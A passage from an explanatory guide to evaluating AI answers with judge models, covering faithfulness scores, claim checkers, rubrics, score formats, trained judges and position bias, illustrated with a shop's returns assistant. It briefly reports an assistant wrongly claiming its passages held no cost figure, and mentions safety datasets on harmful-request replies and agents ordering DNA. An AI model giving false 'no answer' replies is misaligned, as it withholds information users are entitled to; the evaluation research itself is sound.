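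Omissions don't lower F either, because the formula covers only what the answer states. "You have 30 days to return the boots" scores 1, although it leaves out the condition that they must be unworn. A customer who wears them to work for a week loses her refund. Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, add a second score, coverage, which is the share of facts on a reference list that appear in the answer. Suppose the shop's staff list three facts: 30 days, unworn, original box. The short reply includes one of them, so its coverage is 1/3. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

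F1 = 2 × (1 × 1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.5

Someone has to write the list of facts, and an answer gets no credit for a worthwhile fact that the list omits. Martin and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall alongside F1.

MiRAGE is a method for evaluating systems that answer from text, audio and video. On text reports, its coverage score ranked competing systems much as human assessors did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship), compared with 0.55 for an older method, ARGUE. On articles written from videos, Ragas faithfulness had a tau of 0.03 with people's checks of whether the videos supported each statement. But that test covered only three versions of one system on ten topics, and the researchers had to adapt Ragas to check each statement against one video at a time, so it is weak evidence of how well Ragas works on text. When annotators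 rated the same articles for overall quality, their ratings had little relation to whether the videos supported the statements (a tau of 0.12), which makes overall quality ratings a poor way to measure faithfulness.

F also depends on how the model splits the answer. If the model leaves "You can return unworn boots within 60 days for a full refund" as one statement, F is 0, but if it splits the sentence into three statements, about the condition, the deadline and the refund, F is 2/3. Li, Li and colleagues found that their own small judge, before training, lumped together facts that it should have checked one by one. Splitting can also lose context, since nobody can check "They must be unworn" without knowing what "they" are. MiRAGE therefore prompts the model for statements that make sense by themselves. A team that changes its splitting model or prompt has to rescore its old answers before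 comparing them with new ones.

Splitting a summary into statements doesn't always make a judge more accurate. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared methods on four sets of human-labelled summaries using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% with the Ragas prompt, which checks a list of statements, and 76.6% and 77.4% with two prompts that grade a summary as a whole. A much smaller model, MiniCheck-RoBERTa, did better when checking single statements (68.8%) than when grading whole summaries (62.5%). GPT-4o may have done worse with the Ragas prompt partly because wrongly rejected statements add up, as in the calculation above.

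Both formulas work poorly on evasive replies. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" contains no statement about returns, so F may be 0/0. "I'm not sure how long you have to return these boots" tells the customer nothing, but it gets a high relevance score because the obvious question to generate from it is her own. The 2023 formula has no term that lowers the score of an evasive reply.

A claim that the source lacks an answer is even harder to check, because the judge has to search the whole source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it typically costs to add a storey to a house. The assistant replied that its passages didn't contain enough to work out a cost, although one of them gave $100–$300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in all three runs, but it flagged the error when it also had the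 passages.

Refusals can also make a system look better than it is. MiRAGE doesn't score them. Vectara, a company that ranks models by hallucination rate (how often their summaries contain invented material), leaves refusals out of that rate but publishes an answer rate next to it. A model that declines the difficult articles can lower its hallucination rate, but its answer rate falls too.

### Grading relevance against a rubric

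The shop can avoid generated questions altogether by giving a judge the question, the reply and a rubric:

- Pass the reply if it answers everything the customer asked, or if it says plainly that the shop can't answer and tells her whom to contact.
- Fail it if it answers a different question, skips part of the question or hedges without answering.
- Ignore whether the reply is true.

Under this rubric, the "I'm not sure" reply fails, and the judge can output an explanation. Unlike an average similarity of 0.88, the result is a verdict the shop can act on.

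In 2023 the evidence favoured the indirect method. On WikiEval, direct scoring agreed with people about answer relevance only 52% of the time. When ChatGPT chose directly between the two answers, agreement fell to 40%, which is worse than guessing. Es and colleagues noted that the two answers in a pair often differed only subtly. The model they tested is now obsolete, and direct grading of faithfulness has improved a great deal since, so these figures are a poor guide to a current judge. The shop would need to test one on its own labelled replies.

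The third line of the rubric is there because a judge given a question tends to generate its own answer. Kumar and colleagues had a judge check answers to factual questions for errors. It wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers when given the answers alone, 54% when also given the questions, and 15% when given the supporting facts as well. The prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not account for the whole difference. But a relevance judge is always given the question, and it can mark replies wrong from memory instead of scoring their relevance.

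### Models that specialise in checking claims

In the second step of the Ragas procedure, the judge repeatedly decides whether a text supports a statement. A smaller model trained only for that task can replace the judge in this step. One option in the Ragas documentation is HHEM-2.1-Open, a free classifier from Vectara with 110 million parameters. It returns a number between 0 and 1 with no explanation.

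Vectara uses a commercial version of the classifier for its ranking. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the October 2026 results for the latest models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The classifier counted between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries as hallucinations, and those rates include its own mistakes.

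The main public test for claim checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its test set has 29,320 claims, and a checker's score is its balanced accuracy averaged over the datasets. On 15 November 2026, the five best entries scored between 78.5% and 79.5%. Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the best entry has a J of about 0.59, almost the same as the 0.6 of the invented judge in the shoe-shop examples. One commercial model that Hobbs and Hinson ran by itself passed 89% of the supported claims and caught 67% of the unsupported ones, close to the invented judge's 90% and 70%.

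Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, which combines three models and accepts a contradiction only if two of them agree. It scored 79.5%, with a 95% interval from 78.5% to 80.5%, so gaps of less than a point between the leaders are not meaningful. One of the 11 datasets pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, and a typical unsupported summary is right apart from a single detail. The commercial model caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries, its lowest rate on any dataset. GauntletScore caught 33, partly because it checked one sentence at a time. The kind of error these checkers miss most often is therefore one wrong detail in accurate text, like the shop's 60 days.

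Two checkers can also tie on balanced accuracy and make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a choice and a probability instead of text, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8% and Jev's was 73.3%, too close to separate. But Astra passed 14% of the unsupported claims as supported, while Jev passed 23%. Checking 1,000 claims cost $8.93 with Astra and about five cents with Jev. Astra may be worth the price to a shop that loses money on every false promise, but may not be if the shop only wants to track a trend over time.

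Astra gave its verdicts with little reasoning in that test, and the gap between the two may be wider on claims that need reasoning. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found Jev within three points of GPT-6 when a judge can read the verdict directly from the text, but further behind when it has to work the verdict out, as in mathematics, code and logic. For example, a judge can check "You have 60 days" directly against the text, but to check "Your last day to return them is 3 March" it has to count forward from the delivery date.

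Every checker is less accurate on harder material. Tamber and colleagues tested detectors on FaithBench, a set of summaries of articles on which earlier detectors had disagreed. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best balanced accuracy, at 68.8%. When they also showed it nine other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the errors, its balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%. This method should suit the shoe shop well because all its replies draw on one policy, so replies that staff have labelled can serve as examples for judging new ones.

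*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also reports that detectors fall well short of the ceiling on RAG benchmarks, and that a basic LLM judge is competitive with them. It found that labeling errors make detection worse, so they may explain some of the shortfall.

### What the judge has to see

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho ran the most direct test of whether a judge needs the source in its prompt. They used seven public datasets with human labels or answers a program could check. They ran each judge twice on every item with the same instructions, once with the source and once without. The three judges ranged from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude Opus 4.8, whose price per token is 10 to 17 times higher.

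On 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the three judges had balanced accuracies between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Unsurprisingly, using a more expensive judge barely narrowed that gap, since no model can compare a figure such as 60 with a number it hasn't been given. Yet Kumar and colleagues point out that standard judge templates have no slot for the system prompt or policy that the assistant was supposed to follow.

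A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged news summaries when given the article, a human-written reference summary, both, or neither.

| The judge sees the summary and | Correct sentences wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 80% | 56.5% |
| the reference summary | 85% | 55.2% |
| the article | 31% | 76.9% |
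| the article and the reference summary | 70% | 61.8% |

Giving the judge a correct summary along with the article undid most of the benefit, probably because a reference is only one of many acceptable summaries, so a faithful sentence about something it omits looks unsupported. The reference helped on questions with a single right answer, where the judge reached 91.9% with the reference answer alone and 85.2% with the supporting facts alone. The shop could safely give its judge a reference for "How long do I have?" but not for "How do returns work?"

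Giving a judge the wrong source can be worse than giving it none. When the judge saw a passage that belonged to a different question, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source and 7.5 when it had the right one. A bug that pairs replies with the wrong policy page would produce many false complaints, which a team might blame on the assistant.

The judge found 90.8% of the errors that people had marked when it saw only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, compared with 92.7% when it saw the full text. False complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the researchers numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint, false complaints fell to 2.88, and the share of errors found dropped by only half a percentage point. On another dataset, having the judge restate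 the source before its verdict lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 66.5%.

The news-summary results and the shares of errors found are less certain than the LLM-AggreFact result, because a small model decided whether each complaint pointed at a marked error and no person checked its decisions. The researchers tested 81 of the 83 predictions they had written down in advance. Of the results, 50 went in the expected direction, but only 32 reached the size the researchers had set.

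Some products also have the assistant rewrite its answer to address the problems the judge flags. Kumar and colleagues tried this with instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as length or format. Before the rewrite, the answers met 84% of the requirements.

| Feedback to the assistant | Requirements met after one rewrite |
|---|---|
| complaints from a judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
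| an instruction to revise, with no complaints | 87% |
| complaints from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| a program's exact list of the failures | 90% |

When the judge was given only the answer, its feedback criticized the answer for missing requirements it had already met, and the assistant broke those requirements when it revised. In a version closer to a real product, the judge was given the user's request but not the formatting rules, as if those were in a hidden system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by eight points. Even when the judge was given the instructions, its feedback worked barely better than a plain request to revise.

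On questions with supporting facts, the choice of judge made more difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 both had those facts in their prompts. Rewriting answers to address Gemini's complaints raised the share of correct answers by about one percentage point, which could be chance, while rewriting them to address Haiku's raised it by nearly 16. A shop that wants its assistant to act on a judge's complaints therefore has to put its policy in the judge's prompt and check that the rewritten replies are better.

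## Writing the rubric and choosing the form of the verdict

Even with the policy in the judge's prompt, the shop still has to tell the judge what counts as a failure. Husain advises against writing those instructions quickly from a general idea of good customer service. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, he describes a procedure he worked out while helping more than 30 companies, and most of it happens before anyone writes a prompt.

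### Starting from an expert's verdicts

The shop first chooses one person whose decisions will count as right. Husain suggests the director of customer service for a support chatbot and a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. Many developers take the role themselves or give it to their boss, which he calls "a recipe for disaster". Suppose the shop picks its returns manager.

The team then collects replies for the manager to read. Real customers' questions are best, but if there are too few, a model can write more from a description such as "an impatient customer whose order number doesn't exist". The shop's own assistant has to answer all the questions, because the manager needs to see its mistakes.

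The expert passes or fails each reply and writes down why. Husain wants reasons that a new employee could follow, since some of them will go into the judge's prompt. In one of his examples, an assistant cancels a flight as the user asked, and the expert passes the reply but notes that the assistant should have asked for confirmation first. Husain starts with about 30 examples and continues until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. The team fixes any obvious faults at this point.

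The team writes the prompt only after that. Husain's judge prompt for Honeycomb's Query Assistant, which turns plain-English requests into queries, contained a description of the query language, some guidelines, and example queries with the expert's critiques and verdicts. The shop's prompt would contain the policy, the rubric, and a few replies with the manager's reasons.

The team runs the judge on other replies that the manager has graded, reads every disagreement and revises the prompt. The results on those replies soon overstate the judge's accuracy. Suppose the team tries ten versions of the prompt, and each would agree with the manager 80% of the time in the long run. On 90 replies, luck alone would make the best of the ten look 86% or 87% accurate if the versions erred independently. The real effect is smaller because they share most of their wording. With 200 labelled replies, the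 team might put 10 in the prompt, revise against 90 and save 100 for a final comparison. If that comparison goes badly and the team revises again, it needs fresh replies for the next one.

### Why the criteria change

This procedure is harder because the manager doesn't know from the start exactly what she wants. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who use language models at work build checks for a model that picked out names from tweets. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, generates several code checks or judge prompts for each one, and keeps those that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

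Grading the outputs changed the participants' criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another participant, who was unsure what to do about names in hashtags.

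The same written criterion could also mean different things to different people. All nine participants had a rule against hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to return "Nike" without the symbol. Both ended up with a check for the # character, which matched the second person's grades but not the first's.

The shop's manager would run into similar cases. Her rule is that the policy must support what a reply says about returns. Then she reads, "You have about a month." The policy allows 30 days, so the reply is roughly right, but a customer who takes it literally might post her boots on day 31. The manager decides that approximate deadlines fail. She now has to relabel a reply she passed earlier, which said "around four weeks", or the judge will get contradictory examples.

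Not every change of this kind is an improvement. When the manager rules out approximate deadlines, she settles a case her rule left open. But the two participants who went from "all" to "most" may have lowered their standard to fit what the model could do. A team can tell the difference by asking whether the expert would have accepted the new rule before seeing the model fail the old one.

The nine participants worked only briefly on someone else's task, and their criteria may have drifted partly because the task was new to them. A manager who has applied the same policy for years should drift less. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. A new model will make new kinds of mistakes, which may require new criteria. One participant who had written criteria before seeing outputs said the tool should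 make everyone look at 20 examples first.

### A vague rubric and its rewrite

Suppose somebody at the shop had written this before reading any replies:

> Rate the accuracy and helpfulness of the reply from 1 to 10.

A judge could give the 60-day reply a 7 because it is clear, polite and mostly right. Another judge could give it a 2 because the deadline is wrong. Both would be following the instructions. After working through the manager's verdicts, the team might replace it with this:

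> You will see the returns policy, a customer's question and the assistant's reply. Decide whether the policy supports everything the reply says about returns. FAIL if the reply gives a deadline, price, condition or service that the policy contradicts or doesn't mention. Approximate deadlines also fail, so "about a month" fails if the policy says 30 days. PASS if the policy supports every statement about returns, even in different words. Greetings, apologies and offers of further help don't count as statements about returns. Ignore tone, length and whether the reply answers the question. If the policy text is missing, the verdict is CANNOT GRADE. Return JSON with these fields, in this order: "reply_quote", the unsupported words copied exactly from the reply, or an empty string; "policy_quote", the closest sentence in the policy, or an empty string; "reason", one sentence; "verdict".

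For the 60-day reply, the output would look like this:

```
{"reply_quote": "within 60 days of delivery",
 "policy_quote": "Unworn items may be returned within 30 days of delivery.",
 "reason": "The reply gives a longer deadline than the policy.",
 "verdict": "FAIL"}
```

The judge has to find its evidence before it gives a verdict. A program can confirm that both quotations appear in the texts and reject the output if they don't. The "cannot grade" option prevents false failures when a policy page is missing. A separate judge grades relevance, so a failure here always means the assistant said something unsupported about returns.

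The team could also have had a model write the detailed version, but somebody would need to read it closely. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, used OpenAI's o4-mini to expand a six-level rubric for school essays. The new rubric has an invented expert with a doctorate, five dimensions with six levels each, and rules for combining them. But under those rules, an essay at level 3 on every dimension gets no score, because a score of 4 requires at least level 4 on three dimensions and a score of 3 requires at least one dimension at level 2. Most judge models did about as well with this rubric as with the original, so they must have been scoring such essays without relying on the rules.

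### Pass or fail, levels, or marks out of ten

Husain recommends that the judge return pass or fail, as the expert does. He argues that graders interpret the points of a 1–5 scale differently and that nobody knows what to do about a 3. A pass-or-fail verdict makes the expert decide what matters, and the written critique keeps the detail the verdict leaves out. His evidence comes from his consulting work, where experts' verdicts have tended not to correlate with such scores whenever he has compared them.

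Experimental evidence also suggests that judges don't use all the points on a long scale. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) scored answers about meetings as 0, 1 or 2 because of a result from ELITR-Bench, an earlier test of meeting assistants. In that test, GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10 with a detailed rubric, but its grades fell into about three groups, for answers that an expert had rated 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. GPT-4 could therefore tell bad answers from good ones, but not answers the expert rated 6 from those rated 10. The average scores of ten crowdworkers rose more steadily with the expert's, so people could see differences that GPT-4 missed.

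That version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current judge may distinguish more levels. A team can check by grouping labelled answers by the expert's score and seeing whether the judge's average score rises from each group to the next. Even with the 0–2 scale, Perez Tapia and colleagues found that the judge and their one human grader agreed on the best of three systems but disagreed on the order of the other two.

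Named levels are a reasonable compromise when each level leads to a different action. The shop might use "safe to send", "incomplete" and "could cost the customer money", then have staff contact only the customers who received output at the last level. A description of each level gives the judge something to match the output against. RAND's rubric for judging whether a model helped with a harmful request describes four levels: refusal, minimal help, moderate help and full compliance.

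Even when a rubric describes each level, a judge model may apply the levels differently from people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive 2026 models on essays by English learners. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same level as people on 14% of ratings, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 15% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 30%, while a human rater matched the other raters on 51%. All three judges were too harsh on average, so a rule such as "anything below 4 needs attention" would have flagged far more essays using their scores than using the human raters' scores. The judges might still have ranked the essays sensibly, which is enough for comparing two systems but not for setting a pass mark.

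Pass-or-fail verdicts treat a reply that barely passes the same as an excellent one, so they don't show improvement above the passing line. One of Shankar's participants objected that failures lie on a spectrum, because some criteria must always be met while others can sometimes be missed. Separate pass-or-fail checks for each criterion can handle this without a scale. For example, the shop could block a release over a single invented deadline but tolerate a few missing greetings.

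### Averaging the scores a judge might give

In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) tried to get finer scores out of a 1–5 scale. Their judge gets a description of the task and a criterion such as coherence, writes its own evaluation steps, and then fills in a form with a score. They noticed that one number, often 3, tended to dominate and that models gave whole numbers even when told to use decimals, so many answers tied.

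Their remedy uses the probabilities behind the score. Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each number it could write. G-Eval multiplies each possible score sᵢ by its probability p(sᵢ) and adds up the results:

score = p(s₁) × s₁ + p(s₂) × s₂ + … + p(sₙ) × sₙ

Suppose a judge rates the clarity of two replies from the shop's assistant, and 4 is the most likely score for both. (The probabilities are invented.)

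| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Reply B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.7 |

The ordinary scores are tied, but A has the higher weighted score. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so the researchers ran it 20 times on each item and used the frequency of each score instead.

Weighting helped the stronger model only slightly. On a set of summaries that people had rated, it raised the average rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's from 0.502 to 0.514. GPT-3.5's correlation rose more, from 0.346 to 0.401. The method also hides uncertainty. A judge that splits its probability equally between 1 and 5 gets a weighted score of 3, the same as one that puts all its probability on 3. And if a judge reasons at length before giving its score, it may then put nearly all its probability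 on one number, which leaves little to average.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still uses this technique, with GPT-4o as the judge, to score from 0 to 100 how well a model's responses adhere to human values. If the judge gives 30 a probability of 60% and 40 a probability of 40%, the response scores 34. This precision suits research on average differences between models, but it is less useful to the shop, which needs to know whether to send a reply.

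### RAND's comparison of five methods

RAND's study is a direct test of whether elaborate grading methods are worth the trouble. Dev, Paskov and colleagues compared five of them:

- Single rubric: the judge reads the experts' rubric and grades the answer in one call.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric with a persona, detailed rules and examples.
- List of items: the judge checks each required item in a separate call, and a program adds up the points.
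- Criteria decomposition: a model splits a general rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy searches for the wording that produces the smallest errors on a set of practice examples.

The five judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. They graded four datasets that experts had already graded. PERSUADE has 235 school essays, scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench has 596 replies to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3. BioTAQ has 48 long answers about biology, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items. TwistDNA has records of AI agents trying to order a DNA sequence, scored from 0 to 6.

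The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. On the essays, 13.4% is about two-thirds of a point.

| | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |
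| Weaker judge, single rubric | 28.6 | 34.6 | – | 12.9 |
| Non-expert people | 15.9 | – | 18.7 | – |

The single rubric was best or nearly best everywhere, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. The differences between methods (in the rows above the table's second-last) range from nothing on the essays to more than 30 percentage points on HarmBench. The paper's headline figure, a cut in error of 9 to 25 points, measures the benefit of a better model, although the paper attributes it to the single rubric. It compares the main models with the weaker judges in the second-last row, and both used the single rubric.

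Some of the worst results seem to have occurred because particular prompts failed. With the optimised prompt on TwistDNA, four of the five models had the same error, 18.8%. Four different judges would be unlikely to err by the same amount unless the prompt made them all give nearly the same scores. Similarly, with metaprompting on HarmBench, four models had errors of 43.6% or 43.7%. A team that looked at the outputs would probably catch and fix this.

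The optimiser also learned from poor data. GPT-4.1 wrote the practice answers and o4-mini graded them, and Dev and colleagues suspect that the prompts fitted those examples too closely. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well optimisation works with a few hundred real expert labels.

GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in 10 seconds for $0.19, while a person took about five hours and cost $300, at $60 an hour. GPT-4.1 graded the 48 biology answers in 16 seconds for $0.16, while a person took four hours and cost $240. Even at the rates of a crowdworking site, people would have cost at least 400 times as much as the judge. These figures exclude the cost of the expert grades that showed the judge worked well.

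Only three non-experts graded each set. Administrative assistants marked the essays, one person per essay, and research assistants without advanced biology training marked the biology answers. After adjusting for differences between graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues call this a small, preliminary pilot. It supports using a judge model in place of untrained graders but doesn't show that a judge can replace the returns manager.

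### When splitting a rubric helps

Other researchers have had better results from splitting a quality into smaller questions. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaced 1–5 scores with lists of yes-or-no questions. People first divided a quality such as fluency into parts and wrote a question for each, such as whether all the words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o then added questions and removed those that overlapped or didn't fit the quality's definition. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

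They tested 12 judges on summaries and chat replies that people had rated. Average agreement between the judges rose by 0.45. On the summaries, correlation with people's ratings also rose for all 12, compared with G-Eval's 1–5 prompts, but by very different amounts:

| Judge | 1–5 score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 |
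| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Mistral Small | 0.18 | 0.45 |

The judges that did badly with 1–5 scores gained most, and they included GPT-4o, which was not a weak model. Two of the 12 judges did worse with the checklist on the chat replies. The experiment changed both the number of questions and the form of the answer, so some of the gain may come from using yes or no instead of a five-point scale.

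The rise in agreement between judges is weak evidence that their verdicts improved, because a checklist can make judges more consistent without making them right. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, judges agreed with one another more than with people on all seven sets of material with graded levels.

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested whether a judge needs a checklist every time. They ran each judge ten times without one, then added a checklist only where its verdicts had varied. This produced a significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when judges chose between two answers, but none when they scored single answers from 1 to 5. The scoring test had only 250 answers, and its human graders agreed only moderately, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

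"Decomposition" covers several different practices, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with RAND's. RAND's single rubric for BioTAQ already contained a checklist, because the biologists had listed the points each answer needed. The list-of-items method only split the same points across separate calls, so its results aren't evidence against checklists. In the method that did badly on HarmBench, o4-mini invented subcriteria for a rubric that people had applied as a whole. Lee, Kim and colleagues had people choose the subcriteria, because a model choosing them by itself often mixed up coherence with fluency.

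Much of the difference comes from how people scored each task. The biologists gave a point for each item, so adding up items reproduces their scoring. Essay graders weigh the whole essay, so a fixed sum is unlikely to match their scores exactly. HarmBench's scores add up three people's yes-or-no votes, so most would be 0 or 3 if the voters usually agreed. But a weighted average of many subcriteria tends to fall in between.

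HealthBench, OpenAI's test of chatbots' replies to health questions, has the same separable structure as BioTAQ. Physicians wrote criteria for what a reply should contain or avoid, and a judge marks each as met or unmet. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, OpenAI also refined the criteria to suit its judge. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran part of HealthBench themselves, the three general-purpose judges agreed with the majority of human raters on 70% to 80% of verdicts, so judges can still make many errors with a clear list of expert criteria. Agreement can be much higher when the criteria cover simple events. *TRACE Bench* (2026) uses a checklist to record whether a role-playing model completed each part of its task, and the judge matched the majority of seven people on 558 of 600 items, or 93%.

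The judge's strength also matters, mainly because it affects how many items the judge can handle in one call. On BioTAQ, separate calls cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% and GPT-4o mini's from 17.5% to 14.8%, but raised GPT-4.1's from 12.0% to 14.4%. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. On TwistDNA, separate calls made all five models worse. Rao and Callison-Burch's newer judges led to the same overall conclusions whether they read a whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. A team with a current model can therefore start with one call and split it up only if the judge keeps overlooking items.

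For the shop, this means listing deadlines, prices, conditions and services separately, because the manager checks them separately. Libraries such as Zhou and Tan's *AutoChecklist* can generate a first draft of the list. But a reply has to fail if any item fails, because scoring by the share of "yes" answers, as CheckEval does, would hide a wrong deadline just as the Ragas score did. If the shop also wants to judge whether a reply sounds kind, one question about the whole reply is probably better than twenty about its parts.

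### Models trained to grade

All the judges in RAND's main comparison were general-purpose models following a prompt. The alternative is a model trained specifically to grade. Prometheus, an open family of such models, takes a rubric from the user and returns feedback and a score. RAND chose it as a baseline because it was the leading model of its kind for scoring single answers when the project began. It did badly on HarmBench, where its error was 34.6%, while the errors of the five general models, with the same rubric, ranged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

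Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the judge's age, since the version they used on HarmBench was built on a model from the Llama 2 generation. Newer general models then outperformed it without being trained to grade. Its context window was also only 4,096 tokens, too short for TwistDNA's long records. Several other trained judges, including PandaLM and JudgeLM, were unsuitable because they choose between two answers instead of scoring one.

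Newer trained judges have done better. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, the decision model from the claim-checking tests, and Decider, a similar model that Perplexity trained from an open 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and released in October 2026. Both can grade against a whole rubric at once but give no explanations. The researchers compared each with the three inexpensive general judges on nine sets of material, for 27 comparisons per model. Jev was significantly more accurate in four and less accurate in four. Decider was more accurate in eight and less accurate in five.

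Matching the general judges sometimes meant little. On one set of ratings of assistants' replies, always giving the same answer would have been right 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three general judges. The trained models' advantage is price. Jev gave about 5,000 verdicts for six cents. Luna cost 29 times as much, DeepSeek 66 times and Gemini 325 times, or about $20.

Grading 2,000 replies a week with Gemini would cost the shop about $8, so it has little reason to switch. Switching would also mean losing the explanations that help staff fix the assistant. A company that needs a million verdicts a day would pay about $4,100 daily for Gemini and $13 for Jev. It could get most of that saving from a ready-made model, without training anything.

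Training its own judge makes sense for a company only if ready-made judges fail on its held-out labels and it has many more labels to train on. Data that can't leave the company might be another reason, although the company can run an open model such as Decider on its own machines. The criteria must also be stable. When the returns manager rules that "about a month" fails, the shop can add a line to a prompt that afternoon. If it had trained a judge on her old labels, it would have to correct those labels, retrain the model and compare its verdicts with hers again.

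## Biases and run-to-run variation in judge verdicts

Even with a clear rubric, a judge can react to things the rubric doesn't mention. Its verdict may change if someone reverses the order of two answers, pads one with filler, or runs the same prompt again. A bias pushes verdicts in one direction, so grading more answers doesn't remove it. Random changes mostly cancel out over many verdicts, but they make each verdict less reliable.

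### Which answer comes first

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Researchers test for it by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders and counting how often the winner changes. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues made the test hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. When the verdicts were inconsistent, the judges usually picked whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 was partly reacting to the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, the share of pairs on which it favoured the first answer fell from 75% to 11%.

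*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) audited eight newer judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 32% of verdicts for the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12–15% for the strongest judges, a series of MiniMax models.

Other recent judges do worse on other material. When judges of summaries had to pick a winner, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found flip rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The favoured position has also changed since 2023. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), most of the eight judges leaned towards the second answer, and only GPT-5.4 showed no clear lean. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs of summaries,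 and it picked the second summary both times in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 order-dependent pairs and a much weaker lean.

Some verdicts flip by chance when the order of the answers is swapped. If a judge with no position bias picks answer X with probability p each time it sees the pair, two independent verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. A higher flip rate therefore means that the order is affecting the verdict. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports flip rates of 55% across four older families of open models, and 79% for Gemma 2. When the rate is below 50%, a team can separate chance from position bias by also rerunning the judge with the order unchanged.

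The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and call it a tie unless the same answer wins both times. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this rule and other remedies on five judges. On ordinary chatbot answers from MT-Bench, the rule raised all five judges' agreement with people, though only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain (from 63.5% to 68.2%) was statistically significant. But it lowered agreement for all five on 200 LLMBar pairs.

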